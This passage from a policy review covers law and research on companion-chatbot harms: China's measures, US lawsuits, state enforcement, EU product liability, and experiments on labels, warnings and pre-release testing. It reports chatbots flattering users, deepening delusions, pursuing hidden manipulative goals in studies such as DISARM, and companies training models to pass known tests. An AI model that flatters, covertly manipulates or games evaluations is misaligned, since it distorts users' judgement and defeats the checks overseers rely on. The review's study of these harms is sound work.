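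- **Crises.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond calmingly and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is in danger, or they face a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. Users have to provide such a contact when they register.
- **Minors.** Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Companies must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits, where parents can receive safety alerts, block characters and restrict spending.

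The emergency contact goes well beyond most American protocols, which give the user a telephone number and leave them to call it. It could save lives, but some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know, and they may stop confiding in it.

Companies must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must send the assessment report to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that companies have done this. For serious violations, or if a company refuses to correct a problem, regulators can shut the service down and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Fines this small would barely affect a large company, so the power to close the service is the stronger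 deterrent.

The Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for not settling which companies must comply. They also argue that people's mental condition should count in determining who is vulnerable. The special protections are for minors and older people, so an adult with schizophrenia gets only the general ones.

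### Political content

The article that bans excessive flattery also bars companion chatbots from generating anything that endangers national security or honour, incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the authorities' term for unwelcome accounts of the past) or violates "socialist core values". Training data must also conform to these values.

Limiting companions to approved views is hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting users' judgement. A companion that can present only the approved view of a historical event misleads by omission, like the truthful flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' model, and people who trust it may be especially ready to believe it. The measures also require companies to monitor private conversations for signs of distress. A system that can do this can also look for dissent, and people tell companions things they would not post in public.

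The measures are also meant to do more than censor. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling content to dealing with addiction and other psychological harms. Chinese officials had some grounds for concern. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people, although this doesn't show that they had stopped seeing their friends.

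### How Chinese companies responded

The measures allow adults to have virtual partners, but several of the largest companies removed the feature for everyone. Tencent took user-made characters out of its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance announced that it would close the equivalent feature in Doubao on 15 July. Alibaba began closing Qwen's on 10 July, less than a week after telling users. The Next Web (2026) reports that Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", while Chinese state media confirmed that the new rules were the reason.

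Some users complained that the companies could have checked people's identities or charged for access instead of closing the feature, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. Closing it was probably simpler. Companions were a small part of these general assistants, and to keep them the companies would have had to identify every minor and work out what counts as "excessive" catering to users.

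Dedicated companion apps are still operating. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its own companion app, Maoxiang, which had about 3.9 million monthly users in June. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that other apps received an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification. The rules may therefore have moved some of the most attached users from general assistants to apps designed for attachment.

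### Where the two countries differ

Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) observes that American regulators have also identified emotional dependency as a risk, but that China targets the dependency itself, regardless of what the chatbot says. This is a fair description of the rules for adults. American adults are entitled to a notice and, in a crisis, a referral, but most states don't limit how much a companion chatbot may flatter them. The contrast is weaker for minors, because many states restrict emotional manipulation and New York has now banned flattery.

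| | California's SB 243 | New York's new law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No rule | Banned for minors | Banned for all if it causes dependence and damages relationships |
| Virtual partners | Allowed | Banned for minors | Banned for minors |
| Who enforces | Injured users, by suing | Attorney general | Government regulators |
| Money at stake | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies | Fines of up to about $30,000 |

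Little is known about compliance in either country. Nine of the twelve state laws have yet to take effect, and companies in California do not have to start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but under their general consumer protection laws rather than laws on companion chatbots. In China, the closures show that companies took the measures seriously, but not how the surviving apps behave. Outside researchers could easily check compliance with some of the rules. They could, for example, use Maoxiang to repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

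## Lawsuits, consumer-protection enforcement and the free-speech defence

Most American lawsuits over chatbots rely on laws much older than those on companion chatbots. Injured users and bereaved families mainly sue for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, while states accuse companies of deceiving consumers. No court in the leading cases has yet decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's injury.

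### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a claim for **defective design**, the plaintiff must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, and that the design caused the injury. She does not have to show that the company was careless. In California, home to many of the cases against OpenAI, she can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

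Many American courts also want evidence of a safer design that the company could have used. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers this test a poor fit for language models. A carmaker can move a fuel tank without changing the rest of the car, but retraining a model to flatter less may change how it behaves elsewhere. Plaintiffs do have some evidence of a safer design. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo before GPT-4o, and the older model gave fewer delusional replies in the replayed conversations described earlier.

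For **failure to warn**, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger, did not warn people adequately, and could have prevented the injury with an adequate warning. The last point is hard to prove because someone who already believes the chatbot has chosen him for a mission may ignore a warning. The claim is stronger for a child, whose parents could have responded to a warning by taking the app away.

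For **negligence**, the plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, causing a harm it could have foreseen. She might point to the company's failure to test a model for sycophancy before releasing it. Some plaintiffs also argue that the company broke a safety statute, which can itself count as negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) finds this argument in four of eight early cases against OpenAI. Those plaintiffs cite California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. The assisted-suicide law requires deliberate conduct, so it raises the question of intent again.

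To prove a deceptive practice, a state must show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. The state usually does not have to prove that the false claim injured any particular person. It could therefore win by showing that a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knew otherwise, without proving what caused any one teenager's death.

### Causation after a suicide

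American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, so they did not consider the defendant's conduct a legal cause of the death. They made exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to look after the person. Many courts now also consider whether the suicide was foreseeable. This helps families whose relatives told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because the company's system had received the warning.

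A family must also show that the chatbot contributed substantially to the death. The transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but the person who died cannot be asked how much it influenced them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer Adam Raine's questions about self-harm. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT directed him to loved ones, crisis lines and other help "more than 100 times". OpenAI also says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that he broke the company's terms of use.

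If these statements are true, they weaken the family's case but do not defeat it. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out the chatbot's influence, because negligence law generally protects people who were already vulnerable.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. It says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. The complaint attributes his death to months of philosophical conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that life was suffering. No court has tested the lawyers' account. A lack of earlier problems does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, and an investigation can miss a cause that a teenager kept to himself.

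When a user harms someone else, an AI company can argue that it did not cause the user's decision and could not have predicted it. OpenAI takes this position in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him.

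### Where the leading cases stand

Megan Garcia brought the first of these cases in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed her claim that the company had intentionally caused emotional distress. She allowed most of Garcia's other claims to proceed, including wrongful death, and kept Google and the app's founders in the case (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot had caused the death.

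In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the suits involved two teenagers' suicides and other injuries to minors. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and this one left the main legal questions open.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. On 6 November, Tech Justice Law and another organisation filed seven more suits against the company. Four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died. The other three were brought by survivors, including Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had discovered a revolutionary formula. All eight suits make similar allegations, blaming ChatGPT's stored memories, human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant availability and efforts to prolong conversations. The plaintiffs' lawyers also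 state as fact that such chatbots can cause psychosis, which goes further than the medical evidence.

In February 2026, a judge put 12 cases under joint management. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and Raine's father opposed it. The order paused the cases until the court system assigned a judge to run them. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years.

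| Case | Main allegation | Rulings so far | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims could proceed | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Joint management only | Pending |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to four deaths and injured three other people | Joint management only | Pending |
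| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT drove Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother | Joint management only | Pending |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's own suicide | Judge refused to pause or dismiss the case because of the state suit | Pending |

Although the two Soelberg suits share most of their facts, a federal judge found "substantial doubt" in April 2026 that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A jury could decide, for example, that ChatGPT contributed to the killing but not to the suicide, or the reverse.

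Several later suits concern delusions in people who survived. In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic. Such plaintiffs can testify and undergo a medical examination, but they have to distinguish the chatbot's effects from those of an illness they may have had anyway.

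### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech and can also prevent courts from awarding damages for it. In Garcia's case, Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred the entire suit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes that courts have often dismissed claims that books, films or games led someone to violence or suicide.

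Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are at that stage. But AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. This was an early ruling by a single trial judge, and the parties settled before an appeals court ruled on it.

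Much of the dispute is about who is speaking. Garcia's lawyers cited a case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to paying for a business licence. The appeals court held that a cat has no right to free speech. Garcia argued that a chatbot is not a person either, so the company could not claim free-speech rights on its behalf. The company called the comparison "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

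Legal scholars disagree too. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect what AI systems write, largely because people have a right to receive information. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, made a similar case in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), describing AI as a pervasive tool for communicating and creating knowledge. Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He says that a model can write almost anything and its developers don't know what it will write in a given conversation, so they are not communicating through it. The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, likewise told Conway that chatbot output lacks human intent.

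Salib's argument is stronger against the company's rights than against the users'. If a state banned chatbots from discussing abortion, it would restrict what people could learn, even if no human had written the answers. But free-speech protection would not make companies immune from every claim, since American law allows liability for fraud and defamation even though both are speech. Courts would have to decide which chatbot harms are similar enough to fraud or defamation to justify another exception.

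### Regulating design instead of content

Plaintiffs try to avoid the free-speech defence by suing over how a chatbot works instead of the content it produces. Conway accepted this distinction and treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

Cases involving social media companies provide some support. In August 2026, a federal judge again refused to block a Californian law that bars companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). That March, social media companies had already lost cases over harm to minors in state courts in New Mexico and California (Bloomberg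 Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026).

A social media feed delivers posts that other people wrote, so a court can separate the feed from the posts. This is harder with a chatbot, which writes its own words. Age checks, time limits and stored memories are clearly design features, because anyone can describe them without reading a conversation. But flattery consists of words, so a law that forbids a chatbot to tell users they are right comes close to regulating opinions. New York's ban on flattering minors may face a challenge on free-speech grounds for this reason.

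Plaintiffs and legislators could focus on how a company trains and tests a chatbot rather than on what the chatbot says. For example, they could target a company's decision to reward the chatbot for users' thumbs-up ratings or to skip a test for sycophancy. These are business decisions, and a rule about them need not favour any viewpoint. A plaintiff would still have to show that the decision injured her, and the injury would have come through the chatbot's words.

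### State and federal enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and make money from keeping users engaged. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or enforcement, but it is not an accusation of breaking the law.

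In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for these outputs before releasing a model, allow independent audits and notify users who had been exposed to them. The letter was not legally binding, but companies that received it will find it hard to argue later that they could not have foreseen such harms.

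States then began to sue AI companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas has since sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

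OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for teenagers are better than those of many competitors, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said states should make rules for the whole industry rather than single out one company. The free-speech defence is weaker here, at least against the advertising claims, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and OpenAI wrote its own statements about safety. The states may have more trouble proving that such general statements were specific enough to mislead anyone.

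In 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to fine Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no effective way to keep children out. The authority did not have to show that Replika had manipulated or harmed anyone. This makes such cases easier to win, but they do little to change how the chatbot behaves.

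### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows it to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. Families with unresolved claims or unpaid settlements generally have to register as creditors by a court deadline. Most will be paid after lenders whose loans are secured by the company's assets, and may get only part of what they are owed. A family can still ask for a trial to decide the value of a wrongful-death claim, but winning would not increase the money available to pay it.

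In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Buyers in bankruptcy usually take assets free of earlier claims, so claimants will probably have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, any insurance, and other defendants. Google is the most important of these defendants because it is not bankrupt and the pause on lawsuits does not normally protect it. But a claimant would have to show that Google was itself responsible for a product that another company ran.

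States are in a stronger position because the pause does not stop governments from enforcing consumer-protection law, though it limits their ability to collect money. Two days after the filing, a coalition of states told the court that any sale must address the platform's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). How the sale treats users' data also matters to families, because the chat logs may be their best evidence.

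### The EU's new product liability rules

People in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Chatbots released earlier stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

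A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a psychotic episode or a depressive illness could qualify. Ordinary distress would not qualify, and neither would a false belief that did not make the person ill. Purely financial losses are also excluded, so a customer could not claim under the directive if her bank's chatbot persuaded her to make a bad investment.

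The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose documents, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company must then disprove it. These rules would help someone who became psychotic after months of flattery from a chatbot, but they would still need medical evidence that the chatbot probably contributed.

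Companies can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence will be hard to use for sycophancy, which researchers have documented since at least 2023. The directive's preamble may offer a better one, because it says that information is not a product and that the rules should not cover the content of files such as e-books. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information. The claimant would answer that she is suing over the software that wrote the reply, much as Garcia did in Florida.

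## Which legal limits the evidence supports

### Reasons to intervene

Customers usually stop using a bad product, so companies have a reason to improve it and governments have less reason to step in. Customer pressure works poorly when a chatbot distorts its users' beliefs, because few of them notice, as Salvi and colleagues found with book buyers. People also like some of the behaviour that misleads them, including the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so a company that competes on customer satisfaction has a reason to flatter.

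Some of the Claude models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested hardly ever agreed inappropriately, so competition doesn't make flattery inevitable. But that restraint is voluntary. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, concludes in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that social media companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm.

Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose to use the chatbot. Suzanne Adams had no say in what ChatGPT told the son who killed her, and someone quarrelling with a user has no say when the chatbot takes the user's side. Children do choose to use chatbots, but their impulse control and critical thinking are still developing. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told the US Senate that "we cannot repeat the mistakes made with social media". Prinstein (2025) argued that a lack of regulation had let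 social media platforms harm young people.

### The case against

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a detailed case against many of the new rules in August 2026. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) is about minors, but much of its argument applies to adults too.

Ambrose cites Cheng and colleagues' study as proof that users prefer flattering chatbots, and argues that removing the flattery would remove the reason many people use them. This is a good argument for letting adults choose an encouraging companion. It is weaker for people who think they are getting an impartial opinion, as many of the study's participants did, because they have not knowingly chosen flattery.

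Broad rules can also block useful help. Ambrose expects that a vague legal duty to protect children from "harm" would lead companies to restrict conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, including helpful ones, to avoid lawsuits. Many people could lose such help. JCOTS cites a survey in which 13.1% of young Americans, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice.

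The harm is rare, and researchers dispute how far chatbots cause it. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence of a causal link across the population. Ambrose adds that "addiction" is not an accurate term for chatbot use, and one finding supports this caution. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that when Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to use either Replika or word games, the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. But a rare harm can justify a rule if the harm is severe and the rule imposes little burden. British researchers cited by JCOTS note that governments have often regulated unsafe products because of documented injuries to individuals.

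Finally, lawmakers may be repeating old panics about television, video games and social media. Ambrose sees the response to social media as a series of ineffective restrictions based on weak science, while JCOTS sees governments waiting for conclusive science that companies were slow to help produce. JCOTS calls the evidence on social media and mental health largely inconclusive, so neither account settles whether concern about AI is another panic. That uncertainty favours narrow rules that legislators can revise, and JCOTS proposes reviewing the data one year after any law takes effect.

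Both sides see a need for rules, so much of their dispute is about which ones work. Ambrose accepts that recent deaths show a clear need for effective rules, and supports crisis protocols, parental controls and labels on paid content.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

AI disclosure is meant to stop chatbots from passing as people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether it also reduces a chatbot's influence. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure duty took effect, they had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was told to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

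Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label before and during the chat. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But they learned nothing from it, because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to a chatbot.

A single notice is easy to give and worth keeping for people who really are deceived, but repeated reminders may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that telling an isolated person that their only confidant is not human could deepen their distress. They add that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them. They offer no trial of the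 reminders, so the harm is a hypothesis, and the benefit is also untested. Until someone tests repeated reminders, legislators would do better to require one clear notice and an honest answer whenever a user asks if the chatbot is human.

### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without a label. These participants argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it.

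That reaction would hurt an honest campaign. A health department that used a chatbot to explain a vaccine might lose some of its audience by announcing that it wanted to persuade them. But part of the reaction may have come from learning about the order to conceal, which an honest campaign would not give. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that order from the effect of disclosing the intent to persuade.

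Smith and colleagues tested an interface called DISARM, which shows users the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies. The 488 American participants each chose a question they were unsure about and sent a chatbot at least seven messages. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it nudged them towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who opened a tagged reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden incentive it served. They could also open a summary, designed like a nutrition label, that showed what share of the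 replies used a tactic.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was also lower with DISARM, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. People's intention to act on the advice also fell, but less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics.

Of the messages DISARM users sent, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed the substance of the advice and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. These figures include messages from before the notice appeared. People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

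The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM drew on that plan, which users and regulators would not normally have. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after reading that it was manipulative. The study lasted one session, and people often learn to ignore warnings they see every day.

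Smith and colleagues also warn that an interface which exposes manipulation may make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. They call this danger a "protective honeypot".

In the book experiment, by contrast, "Sponsored" labels and a warning made no significant difference to people's choices. Even with the labels, readers scored only 35% on average when asked which books the chatbot had favoured, with those who noticed no bias given a zero. The labels may have contained too little information, since a reader who knows that someone paid to promote one book still doesn't know that the chatbot is making the others sound dull.

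The law should therefore require companies to disclose the goal they have given a chatbot, not only that it is a machine or that a product is sponsored. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, and they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit because a company could lie about its goal. An auditor could compare the disclosure with the chatbot's standing instructions, which is much easier than judging its replies.

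### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version of the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being. Others saw a plain AI label or nothing.

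Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. But neither clearly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect on people's belief that they were right, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, which may be why the flattery still worked. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model resists flattery much better, but she applies her knowledge perfectly to every reply.

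The main risk of such a warning is that users and legislators will believe it has dealt with the problem. A company could also cite it in court. The table compares the tests of labels and warnings.

| What users saw | What researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift in opinion | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| AI label, goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Shift in opinion | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
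| Tactics and hidden incentives (Smith and colleagues) | Shift in belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% (not significant) |
| Warning about flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Conviction of being right | – | No clear change |

Earlier research had similar results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that disclosing that content is AI-generated often changes what people think of it more readily than what they select or share.

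### Accuracy rules and banned techniques

Accuracy rules restrict both confident errors and evidence that a chatbot invents to please or persuade someone. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, such a rule made GPT-4o much less successful at promoting conspiracy theories. But a chatbot can also mislead people by choosing what to show them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes sycophancy as a bias in the data people see, unlike hallucination, which introduces falsehoods. Participants in that study became more confident over three rounds even when the GPT model was left at its default behaviour.

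A general duty to be accurate would also require some authority to decide what is true, and China's rules on political content are already an example of the dangers. Legislators could limit the duty to questions that have an official answer, such as the date of an election or the terms of a savings account. Companies might then have their chatbots answer fewer such questions, but a voter is better off with a link to the election office than with the wrong date.

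Bans on named techniques cover some hidden goals and some tactics that exploit attachment, but they would not stop a company from steering people by carefully choosing which facts to present. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, a chatbot told to use manipulative cues was not significantly more persuasive than one given only the goal. Disagreement among Smith and colleagues' raters suggests that enforcement is also difficult.

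Such bans work best where anyone can recognise a breach, such as a false deadline or an AI companion that keeps pleading after the user has said goodbye. Flattery is much harder to define. Ambrose points out that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another sycophantic. The example is a little unfair, because researchers have narrower definitions. However, New York's S. 9051-B, which covers flattery of minors, does not use one.

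### Age limits and age checks

An age limit keeps children away from all the mechanisms at once, if it works. The case for it comes mainly from research on child development, since there are few studies of minors and chatbots. Limits on companion apps alone would miss much of teenagers' use of AI for companionship. In a British survey cited by JCOTS, 79% of the teenagers had used an AI companion, but they preferred ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose chatbot.

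To identify children, a company has to check adults too. Checking identity documents is accurate, but it ends anonymity and shuts out adults who have no documents. Estimating age from a selfie or from someone's behaviour is less intrusive. Ambrose cites a success rate of 99.3% for one face-scanning service with 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure does not measure how many adults the service mistakes for children, and those adults may then have to hand over more information.

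Ambrose prefers a "child flag", which a parent sets once on a child's device and which apps and websites must check. This requires almost no new data, but it doesn't protect children whose parents don't set it or who borrow another device.

Safer default settings would reduce the need to know anyone's age. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that chatbots should not present themselves as persons to minors by default. JCOTS would give everyone a default model with limited flattery, no human-like persona and no romance, and require an account to unlock other versions. A child who lied about their age would still start with the safer version. Adults could still choose a companion, but those who want intimacy would have to link those conversations to an account.

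### Crisis protocols and private conversations

Crisis protocols can limit the damage when a chatbot distorts someone's judgement, though they do not prevent the distortion. JCOTS describes a test in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis to 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots, and gave specific referrals in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1%. Companion companies could evidently do much better. The test does not show how many people contact the services they are referred to or whether doing so saves them, but the potential benefit is large and giving a referral takes little effort.

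Every protocol requires software to read private messages for signs of distress. How much privacy users lose depends mostly on what the system does after it flags someone. Suppose a system catches 90% of suicidal users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are suicidal in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, the system would flag about 11,300 people in every million, and about seven in eight would be false alarms. Showing a helpline number to those 10,000 or so people does little harm, but calling their parents or the police could do a great deal.

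A bill that failed in Virginia would have required AI companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours of a user showing signs of a mental health crisis. Ambrose objects to a federal bill that would have companies keep logs of children's conversations, pointing out that some children ask a chatbot about their sexuality or health because they do not feel safe asking at home. A better rule would require companies to refer users to help at any sign of danger, but allow them to contact outsiders only when the danger is immediate and a trained person has reviewed the conversation. It should also forbid companies to use signs of distress for advertising.

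### Testing long conversations before release

Tests before release can detect flattery and repeated agreement before anyone gets hurt, and they do not require companies to collect more data about users. In the conversations Moore and colleagues replayed, models differed enough for such tests to be useful. The test conversations need to be long, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

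Tests also need to include users who sound certain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. "I am convinced" produced more agreement than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. Models were also more sycophantic about hobbies and relationships than about medical subjects. A test made up of neutral medical questions would therefore make a model look safer than it is.

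Testing costs money and delays releases, which hurts small companies more than large ones. Companies may also train their models to pass a known test, so regulators would need to keep some of the test conversations secret and replace them regularly. Nobody has yet shown that compulsory testing reduces harm. JCOTS wants companies to file risk assessments with the state, but admits that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee AI law. Regulators would also need a remedy when a product fails. Georgetown Law (2025) suggests recalling chatbots if a company cannot stop dangerous flattery, as other industries recall faulty products.

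### Training for approval and time spent

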